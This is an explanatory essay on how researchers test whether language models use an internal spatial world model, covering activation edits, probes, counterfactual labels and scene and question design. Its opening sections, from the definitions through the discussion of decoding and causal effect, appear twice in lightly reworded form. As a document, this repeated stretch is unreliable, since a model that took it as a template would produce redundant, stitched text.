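# Testing whether a language model uses an internal world model to predict the next token in spatial reasoning

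## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Suppose the text is "The cup is to the left of the plate. The plate is to the left of the fork. Relative to the cup, the fork is to the". A capable model will usually put most of the probability on "right". It might compute where the three objects are from the sentences and take the answer from that arrangement, or it might use patterns of wording that happen to favour the correct word, without representing the arrangement at all. Because the output looks the same in both cases, researchers study the numbers inside the model as it processes the text, change the ones that seem to encode an object's position, and check whether the predictions change to match. This kind of test goes back to Othello-GPT, a small network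 that predicts moves in a board game. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) made the corresponding claim for sentences about objects in space.

The answer bears on whether a model that does well on familiar scenes will also do well on arrangements unlike those in its training text, and on whether someone can predict what a model will do by inspecting its internals.

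### How text becomes a prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something and adds the result, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, set out:

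$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the computation in that layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the numbers the network computes are its activations. The attention mechanism, which is part of $F_\ell$, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "fork" can carry information about the plate. Because each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, information from an early layer can stay there until a later layer uses it, or remain to the end without any layer using it.

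After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. That gives every token a raw score, its logit $z$, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. When only two answers matter, the convenient measure is the logit margin, $m = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{left}}$, because

$$\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{left}}} = e^{m}.$$

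At a margin of 0, the two words are equally probable; at 2, "right" is about seven times as probable as "left". If a change to the model makes both words less likely by the same factor, the margin stays the same.

### Directions and subspaces

A single number in the vector usually helps encode several unrelated things, as van Duijn and colleagues explain. The common working assumption is that a property, such as left or right, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of many numbers. A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few such directions.

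In a toy model whose vectors have three numbers, position on a table-top could correspond to two directions, $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ for left to right and $v = (0, 0, 1)$ for near to far. Together they span a two-dimensional subspace, or plane. If the vector for a cup is $(5, 0, 2)$, its reading along $u$ is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 3$ and its reading along $v$ is 2, so the cup is three units right of the centre and two units back. Subtracting the parts of the vector that lie along $u$ and $v$ leaves $(3.2, -2.4, 0)$, which can carry other information, such as that the object is a cup.

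To put the cup three units *left* of the centre, we subtract $6u$, which gives $(1.4, -4.8, 2)$. The left-right reading is now −3, while the near-far reading and the remainder are unchanged. This kind of deliberate change to the activations while the model runs, with the text kept the same, is called an edit. In a real model, researchers don't know the directions beforehand, so they estimate them, often with a probe, which is a small predictor trained to read positions from the activations.

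### What counts as a world model

In AI research, "world model" has several meanings, including a system that simulates what would happen if an agent took some action. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a narrower definition that covers only the current state of the world. Applied to a scene described in words, the definition requires that the network represent the objects' positions, compute them rather than merely carry them over from the text, and use them to produce its output.

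The formal version cuts the network in two. A scene $w$ gives rise to a text $\alpha(w)$. The layers before the cut, $f_1$, turn the text into activations, and the layers after it, $f_2$, turn the activations into predictions. The activations contain a world model if there is a function $g$ such that

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified picture of the scene, here the list of object positions. In words, reading the positions off the activations gives the same list as looking at the scene. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ have to be simple, and $g$ is typically linear, like the readings in the cup example. Without that restriction a powerful $g$ could work out the positions for itself from any activations that preserve the text, and its success would reveal little about the network.

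Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers it from the input. In "The cup is to the left of the plate," for example, a function can recover the relation by checking for the word "left." If the sentences always name the objects in the same order, a linear function of the words can also recover the relation from a chain of two statements by adding up the steps. Varying the order prevents this. A world model counts as *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output either. The one-word answer "left" gives the relation that the question asked about, but not the positions of all the objects in the scene.

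Use of the world model is a separate condition, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call causality. A causally complete world model would determine the whole output, and they think anyone is unlikely to find one in ChatGPT. The weaker condition is that the world model determines some aspect of the output. Their example is a neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's value tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed the value at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one, although the neuron alone did not determine the next character.

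Accuracy is not part of the definition of a world model. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but it seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A world model can hold for only certain kinds of input, in which case it is a *local* world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local world models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

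### Pattern matching, and the range in between

Pattern matching means producing answers from regularities of wording, without a representation of the configuration. It need not involve memorising answers. A model might tend to answer with whichever direction word the description used last, switch to the opposite word when the question names the objects in reverse order, and have thousands of similar rules for other phrasings. Enough of these crude rules could cover most ordinary scenes. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan without a coherent map of the streets. Its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random.

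*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) places language models on a range from a "bag of heuristics" to a robust world model. A language model with a robust world model should handle new layouts, and familiar layouts in a new format. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, solved 86% of five-by-five mazes when it reasoned step by step from a list of connected cells, and 34% when the mazes were drawn as grids of characters. That gap looks more like heuristics than a robust world model. But the evidence is behavioural, and the researchers caution that a model may encode spatial structure internally and fail to use it under some prompts.

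Most real systems probably fall in the middle of the range. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for networks that combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, and Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, supposes that people mix the two as well. She also describes how a group of student researchers found that Othello-GPT seems to compute its internal board from a large collection of local rules, for example that a square is empty if the move naming it does not come before a certain other move. Some of the rules contradict one another, but together they nearly always give the right board. So heuristics can produce a representation of the state as well as replace one. Editing the encoded positions tests whether the later layers rely on them, but not whether the earlier layers computed them by one general procedure or by many special-case rules.

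### The claim, stated exactly

Let $T(C)$ be a text that describes configuration $C$, and let $q$ be a question placed after it. Let $h(T(C), q)$ be the activations at the chosen layer, and $f_2$ the rest of the computation up to the predictions. The edit $E$ changes the position of one object in the spatial subspace, so that the activations now encode $C'$. The claim is that, for answers to spatial questions,

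$$f_2\big(E(h(T(C), q))\big) \approx f_2\big(h(T(C'), q)\big).$$

On the left, the text describes $C$ while the activations encode $C'$. On the right, the same model runs unedited on text rewritten to describe $C'$.

Suppose the description places the cup left of the plate and the fork right of the plate, and the edit moves the cup to the far right. The model should change its answer from "left" to "right" when asked where the cup is relative to the plate, and from "right" to "left" when asked where the plate is relative to the cup. Its answer about the fork and the plate should not change. An edit that only made the word "right" more likely would produce the correct answer to the first question but not the second.

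The claim is also about the size of the change. If the margin for "right" over "left" on the cup question is −3 with the original text and +2.5 with the rewritten text, the edited run should give a margin near +2.5. A move from −3 to −1 is in the right direction but much too small. The standard is the model's own prediction on the rewritten text, not the correct answer. If the model gives a wrong answer when the text states $C'$ in plain words, the edited run should give the same wrong answer, and the mistake does not count against the edit.

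Comparing more texts could not replace the edit, because words and positions vary together in ordinary text. Any description that puts the cup on the left also contains the words that put it there. The edit separates the two because it leaves the original sentences in the input. The match can therefore only extend to spatial answers, since a model that has to repeat the first sentence should repeat it unchanged. Later layers can also draw on tokens that the edit did not change, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss for Othello-GPT, so a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one.

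### Decoding, causal effect and reliable use

Writers often treat three claims as one: that positions can be decoded from a model's activations, that changing an encoded position alters the model's predictions, and that the model relies on encoded positions dependably across questions. People who disagree about whether language models have world models may also be using the term in different senses. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense, in which the state of the world can be decoded, from a strong sense, in which the representation is also coherent, causally used and able to support generalisation to new situations.

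To show decoding, a probe must predict positions in scenes it was not trained on, and do so better than an equally simple predictor given only the words. This establishes that the activations contain the information, but not that any later computation depends on it. Suppose the activations store the cup's position in two separate numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the later layers use only $b$. A probe on $a$ will predict the position perfectly, but editing $a$ will not change the model's output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the general form of this example. They add that in a space with very many dimensions, some linear function will probably correspond to some simple fact about the world, whether or not the network uses it.

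*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes the same view of models that process images. After probes found the left-to-right order of two coloured squares, the experimenters swapped the activations for the left and right of the picture with those from another image. They did this once for the squares alone and once for the squares together with the background around them. They concluded that the order information was spread over the background as well as the squares, which a probe at the squares alone would not have shown.

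Showing a causal effect therefore requires an intervention and a comparison showing that the effect is specific to space. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) provides both for text. Replacing a model's activations with those from a different spatial state shifted its outputs towards that state. The shift was strongest in layers 14 to 18, and there was almost no effect in the final layers. Removing the internal features most closely tied to space cut accuracy by 29% on orientation tasks and by 14.5% on tasks in which the model follows a program of spatial steps, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. I count this as good evidence that the representations affect the model's outputs, but the full claim involves more than that.

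## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Suppose the text is "The cup is to the left of the plate. The plate is to the left of the fork. Relative to the cup, the fork is to the". A capable model will usually put most of the probability on "right". It might use the sentences to compute where the three objects are and get the answer from that arrangement, or it might rely on regularities of wording that happen to favour the correct word, without representing any arrangement. The output looks the same in both cases, so researchers study the numbers inside the model as it processes the text, change the ones that seem to encode an object's position, and check whether the predictions change to match. This form of test goes back to Othello-GPT, a small network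 that predicts moves in a board game. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) made the corresponding claim for sentences about objects in space.

The answer bears on whether a model that does well on familiar scenes will also do well on arrangements unlike those in its training text, and on whether someone can predict what the model will do by inspecting its internals.

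### How text becomes a prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something and adds the result, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, set out:

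$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the computation in that layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call the numbers the network computes its activations. The attention mechanism, which is part of $F_\ell$, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "fork" can contain information about the plate. Because each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, information from an early layer can stay there until a later layer uses it, or stay to the end without any layer using it.

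After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. That gives every token a raw score, its logit $z$, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. When only two answers matter, the convenient measure is the logit margin, $m = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{left}}$, because

$$\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{left}}} = e^{m}.$$

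When the margin is 0, the two words are equally probable, and when it is 2, "right" is about seven times as probable as "left". If a change to the model makes both words less likely by the same factor, the margin doesn't change.

### Directions and subspaces

A single number in the vector usually helps encode several unrelated things, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, so one number is unlikely to stand for left and right alone. Researchers commonly work on the assumption that a property corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of many numbers. A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few such directions.

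In a toy model whose vectors have three numbers, position on a table-top might correspond to two directions, $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ for left to right and $v = (0, 0, 1)$ for near to far. These directions span a two-dimensional subspace, which is a plane inside the three-dimensional space. If the vector for a cup is $(5, 0, 2)$, its reading along $u$ is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 3$ and its reading along $v$ is 2, so the cup stands three units right of the centre and two units back. Subtracting $3u$ and $2v$ from the cup's vector leaves $(3.2, -2.4, 0)$, which can carry other information, such as that the object is a cup.

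To put the cup three units *left* of the centre, we subtract $6u$, which gives $(1.4, -4.8, 2)$. The left-right reading is now −3, while the near-far reading and the remainder are unchanged. This is an edit, a deliberate change to the activations while the model runs, with no change to the text. In a real model nobody knows the directions beforehand, so researchers estimate them, often with a probe, a small predictor trained to read positions from the activations.

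### What counts as a world model

In AI research, "world model" can mean several things, including a system that simulates what would happen if an agent took some action. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) proposed a narrower definition that covers only the current state of the world. Under this definition, a network has a world model of a scene described in words if it represents the positions of the objects, has computed those positions rather than merely carried them over from the text, and uses them to produce its output.

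The formal version cuts the network in two. A scene $w$ gives rise to a text $\alpha(w)$. The layers before the cut, $f_1$, turn the text into activations, and the layers after it, $f_2$, turn the activations into predictions. The activations contain a world model if there is a function $g$ such that

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified picture of the scene, here the list of object positions. In words, reading the positions off the activations gives the same list as looking at the scene. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ have to be simple, and $g$ is typically linear, like the readings in the cup example. Without that restriction a powerful $g$ could work out the positions for itself from any activations that preserve the text, and its success would reveal little about the network.

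Two further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers it from the input. "The cup is to the left of the plate" states the relation, so a function that checks for the word "left" can find it. The same problem arises with a chain of two statements if the sentences always name the objects in the same order, because a linear function of the words can then add up the steps. Varying the order removes this shortcut. A world model counts as *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output either. The one-word answer "left" gives the relation being tested but not the positions of all the objects in the scene.

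Use is a separate condition, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call causality. A causally complete world model would determine the whole output, and they doubt anyone will find one inside ChatGPT. Under the weaker condition, the world model determines some aspect of the output. Their example is a neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's value tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held the value at zero and positive text when they held it at one, but the neuron alone did not determine the next character.

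Accuracy is not part of the definition. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but it seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A world model can also hold for only certain kinds of input, in which case it is a *local* world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local world models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

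### Pattern matching, and the range in between

Pattern matching means answering from regularities in the wording, without representing the configuration. A model can do this without memorising answers. It might favour the last direction word in the description, switch to the opposite word when the question names the objects in reverse order, and have thousands of similar rules for other phrasings. Each rule is crude, but enough of them could cover most ordinary scenes. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan without a coherent map of the streets. Its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random.

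In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) place models on a range from a "bag of heuristics" to a robust world model. Unlike a bag of heuristics, a robust world model should handle new layouts, and familiar layouts in a new format. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, solved 86% of five-by-five mazes when it reasoned step by step from a list of connected cells, and 34% when the text drew the mazes as grids of characters. This drop looks like the heuristic end of the range, but the evidence is behavioural, and the researchers caution that a model may encode spatial structure internally and fail to use it under some prompts.

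Most real systems probably fall in the middle of the range. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for networks that combine a world model with various heuristics, and Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, supposes that people mix the two as well. She also describes how a group of student researchers found that Othello-GPT seems to compute its internal board from a large collection of local rules, for example that a square is empty if the move naming it does not come before a certain other move. Some of the rules contradict one another, yet together they nearly always give the right board. So heuristics can produce a representation of the state as well as replace one. An edit tests whether the later layers rely on the encoded positions, but it doesn't show whether the earlier layers computed those positions by one general procedure or by many special-case rules.

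### The claim, stated exactly

Let $T(C)$ be a text that describes configuration $C$, and let $q$ be a question that follows it. Let $h(T(C), q)$ be the activations at the chosen layer, and $f_2$ the rest of the computation up to the predictions. The edit $E$ changes the position of one object in the spatial subspace, so that the activations now encode $C'$. The claim is that, for answers to spatial questions,

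$$f_2\big(E(h(T(C), q))\big) \approx f_2\big(h(T(C'), q)\big).$$

On the left, the text describes $C$ but the activations have been edited to encode $C'$. On the right, the same model runs unedited on text rewritten to describe $C'$.

Suppose the description places the cup left of the plate and the fork right of the plate, and the edit moves the cup to the far right. The model's answer should switch from "left" to "right" when it is asked where the cup is relative to the plate, and from "right" to "left" when it is asked where the plate is relative to the cup. Its answer about the fork and the plate should not change. An edit that only made the word "right" more likely would produce the first switch but not the second.

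The claim also concerns the size of the change. If the margin for "right" over "left" on the cup question is −3 with the original text and +2.5 with the rewritten text, the edited run should give a margin near +2.5. A move from −3 to −1 is in the right direction but much too small. The test compares the edited run with the model's own prediction on the rewritten text, rather than with the correct answer. If the model gives a wrong answer when the text states $C'$ explicitly, the edited run should give the same wrong answer, and the mistake does not count against the edit.

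The edit is needed because words and positions vary together in ordinary text. Any description that puts the cup on the left also contains the words that put it there, so comparing more texts could not separate the two. The edit changes the position in the model's internal representation but leaves the original sentences in the input. The match can therefore only extend to spatial answers, since a model asked to repeat the first sentence should still repeat it unchanged. Later layers can also draw on tokens that the edit did not touch, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss for Othello-GPT, so a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one.

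### Decoding, causal effect and reliable use

Writers on this subject often conflate the claims that positions can be decoded from the activations, that changing an encoded position changes the predictions, and that the model relies on encoded positions dependably across questions. Part of the confusion comes from the term "world model". Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense, in which the state of the world can be decoded, from a strong sense, in which the representation is also coherent, plays a causal role and helps the model generalise to new situations. People who argue about whether language models have world models may mean different things by the term.

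To show decoding, a probe must predict positions in scenes it was not trained on, and do so better than an equally simple predictor given only the words. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that any later computation depends on it. For example, the activations might hold the cup's position in two separate numbers, $a$ and $b$, while the later layers use only $b$. A probe could then read the position perfectly from $a$, but editing $a$ would not change the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the general form of this example, and add that in a space with very many dimensions, some linear function will probably pick out some simple fact about the world, whether or not the network uses it.

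*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes the same view of models that process images. After probes found information about left-to-right order, the experimenters swapped the activations for the left and right squares in a picture with those from another image, once for the squares alone and once with the surrounding background. They concluded that the order information was spread across the squares and the background, so an edit confined to the squares would have missed part of it.

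Showing a causal effect therefore requires an intervention and a comparison showing that the effect is specific to space. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) provides this kind of evidence for text. Replacing a model's activations with those from a different spatial state shifted its outputs towards that state, most strongly in layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the final layers. Removing the internal features most closely tied to space cut accuracy by 29% on orientation tasks and by 14.5% on tasks in which the model follows a program of spatial steps, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that the representations contribute to the model's answers. However, a shift towards the other state is a weaker result than matching the outputs the model gives when the description itself is rewritten, and the model kept some accuracy after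 the removal, so it may also reach answers in other ways.

An effect in only some cases does not amount to reliable use, and an average can hide the difference. If an edit raises the margin by 4 in a quarter of the scenes and does nothing in the rest, the mean shift is 1, the same as if the edit had raised the margin by 1 in every scene. The model may also use a representation for one kind of question but not for another. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "deployable" in a context if it plays a causal role in the response there, and "inert" if it does not. A representation is "flexibly deployable" if it also plays that role in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it.

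In one experiment, four open-weight models received long sequences of unrelated words, each generated from a hidden grid or line on which every word had a place. As the sequences grew, the distances between the models' activations for the words came to match the distances on the hidden map. When a model continued its own sequence, it reliably produced a word that was a valid next step. When the same kind of sequence was in a user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer, the models were less reliable, even though the maps in their activations were about as good or slightly better. A good internal map therefore does not guarantee good predictions. This comparison uses decoding and accuracy, without edits to the activations, so it does not prove that the map produced the good answers in the easier condition. A model can also continue such a sequence by repeating pairs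 of words that have already appeared.

Evidence for reliable use has to be just as broad. After the edit, the model's predictions should match those it makes from the rewritten description in each scene and under different wordings. They should match for questions that ask about the moved object from either side and for questions about objects that did not move. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms, these tests measure how far a local world model extends.

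## Choosing scenes and questions, and fixing the expected answers

Tehenan and colleagues tested their edit with one kind of question. They added a vector for a direction such as "right" to the activations at the final token, asked the model which direction the object was in, and counted a success if the reply matched the word for that direction. The edit could succeed either by changing the object's position in the model's internal representation or by only making the word "right" more likely, so asking the same question in more scenes cannot separate the two explanations. The experimenter needs questions that would get different answers under the two explanations, and needs to write down the expected answers before running the edit.

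### A constructed example

The answers for this constructed example come from the scene's layout, not from a model's output. The text is "The red cup is left of the book. The book is left of the lamp." From left to right, the configuration is cup, book, lamp. The edit should move the cup to the right of the lamp, so the target configuration is book, lamp, cup.

| Question | Before the edit | Expected after the edit | Output-word steering towards "right" | Edit that carries the cup only past the book |
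|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup relative to book | left | right | right | right |
| Book relative to cup | right | left | right (wrong) | left |
| Cup relative to lamp | left | right | right | left (wrong) |
| Book relative to lamp | left | left | right (wrong) | left |
| Leftmost object | cup | book | cup (wrong) | book |
| Colour of the cup | red | red | red | red |
| Matches with the expected answers | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

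Suppose the output-word steering is strong enough that the model answers "right" whenever a question asks for a direction. The model then gives the expected answers about the cup relative to the book and the lamp, and still says the cup is red. But it also says the book is to the right of the cup, which contradicts its first answer, and to the right of the lamp, although neither the book nor the lamp moved. When asked for the leftmost object, it still answers "cup", because a higher score for "right" doesn't affect the choice between "cup" and "book". These answers are enough to detect the fault, though one can also measure directly how much the added vector raises the score for "right".

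An edit that does nothing scores 2 out of 6, because two of the answers should stay the same. Those two questions catch edits that change too much. The colour question is the weaker of the two, because the word "red" remains in the text and later layers may read it from there even if the edit has damaged the vector for the cup. A correct colour is therefore only weak evidence that the vector is intact, though a wrong one would be a clear sign of damage.

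A standard check is to ask where the cup is relative to the book, and then where the book is relative to the cup. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) reversed the roles of two objects in a question while keeping the scene, and separately swapped the objects' positions while keeping the question. Either change reverses the correct answer, so a model that always gives the same reply gets at most one question in each pair right. Some of the language models they tested scored 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs.

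Researchers who change facts that a model learned in training use a similar list of checks. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tests whether the logical consequences of the new fact also change, whether the model still gives the new answer when the question is paraphrased, and whether other facts stay the same. For instance, giving the musician Prince a different sibling should not change who his mother was. Because a fact can have so many consequences, those tests only cover facts within two steps of the edit, whereas a scene with three objects is small enough to check every left-right relation.

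### Naming the whole target configuration

The edit in the last column of the table moved the cup in the correct direction, but not far enough. If the experimenter had only set out to "put the cup to the right of the book", they could not have called this a failure. Three of the six possible orders fit that description: book, cup, lamp; book, lamp, cup; and lamp, book, cup. Questions about the cup and the book have the same answers in all three, but the answers differ for questions about the cup and the lamp, the book and the lamp, and the leftmost object.

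None of them is an obvious default either. When people learn that something they believed about an arrangement is false, they also have to decide which object to move. *Minimality Criteria in Spatial Belief Revision* (2014) reports that they do not simply choose the revision that moves the fewest objects, and I see even less reason to assume that a language model would.

The expected answers should therefore come from a full list of positions. Let the cup be at 0, the book at 1 and the lamp at 2, and let the edit set the cup to 3. If $x_a$ is the position of object $a$, the expected answer for $a$ relative to $b$ is

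$$\text{answer}(a,b) = \begin{cases}\text{right} & \text{if } x_a > x_b\\ \text{left} & \text{if } x_a < x_b\end{cases}$$

and the leftmost object is the one with the smallest $x$. The edit that carried the cup only past the book corresponds to a cup at 1.5. A short program can apply these rules to thousands of scenes. Psychologists have used much the same procedure as a theory of human reasoning. *The Predictive Power of Spatial Relational Reasoning Models* describes a program that places A at 0 and B at 1, puts C in the first free position that fits the next statement, and then reads off that A is left of C.

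Neural network researchers call a program like this a high-level causal model, a simple account of the computation whose variables can be changed by hand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) notes that because the causal model is fully known, the result of changing a variable in it is known in advance. The experimenter then makes the corresponding change in the network and compares the outputs. One network in that paper answered every ordinary input correctly but gave wrong answers under some of these changes, so high accuracy on unedited text does not guarantee correct answers after an edit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the expected output the "counterfactual label" and scores the proportion of examples in which the network's output matches it.

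Fixing the target beforehand also makes a chance success less likely. Three objects form three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of left-right answers. Six fit some order of the objects. The other two are circular, for example with the cup left of the book, the book left of the lamp and the lamp left of the cup. If an edit made the model answer at random, its answers would still fit a possible order 75% of the time, and an experimenter who chose the target afterwards could count all of those as successes. Random answers would match a target fixed beforehand only 12.5% of the time.

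### Relations that no sentence states

The first sentence of the example states the relation between the cup and the book, so a model can answer a question about them by copying the direction word from that sentence. It can't do this for the cup and the lamp, because no sentence relates them. The relational tasks in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* use this second kind of question. The model is given relations such as "A left of B, B above C" and has to work out the relation between two objects that no sentence links directly, answering with a single token. The objects are abstract, so knowing where real objects usually stand doesn't help.

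A model can still use pattern matching to answer a question about an inferred relation. Both sentences in the example use "left", which is also the correct answer for the cup relative to the lamp, so a model that repeats the only direction word in the text gets it right. Changing the second sentence to "The lamp is right of the book" removes this shortcut.

Moving an object also changes which relations the text states. The rewritten description would be "The book is left of the lamp. The lamp is left of the red cup." It states the relation between the cup and the lamp but only implies the one between the cup and the book, while the original does the opposite. If the model is more confident about stated relations, this will account for part of the difference in its margins between the two texts. The edited run would then have to match a margin that depends on a sentence missing from its input.

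Adding a fourth object solves the problem. If the original order is cup, book, lamp, plate and the target order is book, lamp, plate, cup, the cup's position relative to the lamp changes from "left" to "right", but neither description states that relation. In general, a description that states only the relations between neighbours in a row of $n$ objects leaves $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ relations to infer, which is one for three objects, three for four and six for five.

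### Order of mention, wording and new objects

If every description lists the objects from left to right, an object's position in the scene always matches its position in the text, so an edit that appears to change the scene position may be changing the text position. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) showed that this risk is real. Zhou gave models lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear," and recorded how the activations at the last token changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Averaging this change over many lists gave a vector for moving from one place in the list to another. Zhou then added such vectors to the models' activations on questions about new lists of four facts, with new names and foods. Qwen2.5-7B answered with the fact at the intended place in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Random vectors of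 the same length almost never had this effect.

An experimenter could therefore find a clean direction in the activations, edit along it, and see the answers change, even though the edit changed only which sentence the model uses. Zhou's main tests are about who eats what, and spatial questions may work differently, but varying the order of mention takes very little effort.

The order of the sentences should vary as well as the order of the names, because swapping two names within a sentence may leave the problem in place. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Zhou found that in at least 96% of such cases, the activations after the question were closer to the pattern for the fact's place than to the pattern for the name's place. As an example of reordered sentences, "The book is left of the lamp. The red cup is left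 of the book" describes the original configuration, but the leftmost object now appears only in the last sentence.

Song and colleagues described each scene in both directions along the relevant axis and worded the questions in two ways. "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" names the square first, while "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?" names it second and has the same correct answer. If the questions list the possible answers, they should offer "left or right" for half of the scenes and "right or left" for the other half. The order should stay the same within a before-and-after comparison, as it did in Song and colleagues' pairs, so that reordering the options cannot cause a change in the answer.

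Yes/no questions are a poor choice because a model can score well by giving a default answer. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) included a yes/no task about rotation on which Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% in English and between 0% and 3% in most other languages. The English score looks more like the result of a default answer that happened to suit the English items than of an ability to rotate scenes.

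The scenes used to find the spatial subspace should not share objects with the scenes used to test the edit. Otherwise the edit may depend on something the model encodes about particular objects, such as cups. Zhou used new names and foods for the tests, and made sure the four possible answers in a list began with different tokens. For the question about the leftmost object, the objects' names should also begin with different tokens, so that the predicted token shows which object the model has chosen.

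The wording should also differ between the texts used to find the subspace and those used to test the edit. Zhou switched from plain lists to short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences. The success rate fell from 84% to 45% for Qwen, from 54% to 42% for Gemma and from 36% to 14% for Llama, even though the facts were still easy to find.

### A fixed viewpoint

A question has no single expected answer if its text can mean two things. In "A person is in front of the car," the front may be the car's own or the side nearest the observer. If the car faces away from the observer, a person standing at its bonnet is in front of it on the first reading and behind it on the second, so either answer could be scored as correct unless the experimenter has chosen a reading. The person may also be inside or outside the car, since a car is a container. *FoREST* (2025), a test of how models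 handle such frames of reference, distinguishes all four combinations and specifies the viewpoint by adding a clause such as "from the camera's perspective".

*Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025), a benchmark that pairs images with captions, always uses the camera's view and leaves people out of the scenes, so that "left" always means the camera's left. Most of its questions contrast direct opposites, because words like "near" and "far" leave more room for judgement. In a text-only test, it also helps to choose objects that have no front, such as balls and vases. This matters most for "in front" and "behind", the relations on which Tehenan and colleagues had their lowest success rates.

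After the text sets a viewpoint, the questions should keep to it. Pan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on facts about single objects in English but about 23% on tasks that involved changing viewpoint or working out directions from a viewpoint. Native speakers who attempted a sample of the viewpoint tasks without taking notes scored 0% in all eight languages. If a test combined an edit with a change of viewpoint, we would learn very little about the edit from a wrong answer.

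### Keeping only scenes the model can answer

Some models cannot answer these questions even without an edit. On the English relational tasks in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, Qwen2.5-7B answered about half the questions correctly, and Llama-3-8B answered 8 of 200 correctly. Guessing among a few options should score higher than Llama-3-8B did, so the answer format may be part of the problem. Whatever the cause, a failed edit in such a model is hard to interpret.

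The usual remedy is to screen scenes for competence before making any edit. The experimenter runs the model on the original description and on the rewritten one, and keeps the scene only if the model answers every question correctly in both cases. For scenes that pass, the model's answers to the rewritten description are the correct ones, so a table like the one above can serve as the standard for the edited run. The experimenter still has to take the target margins from the run on the rewritten description.

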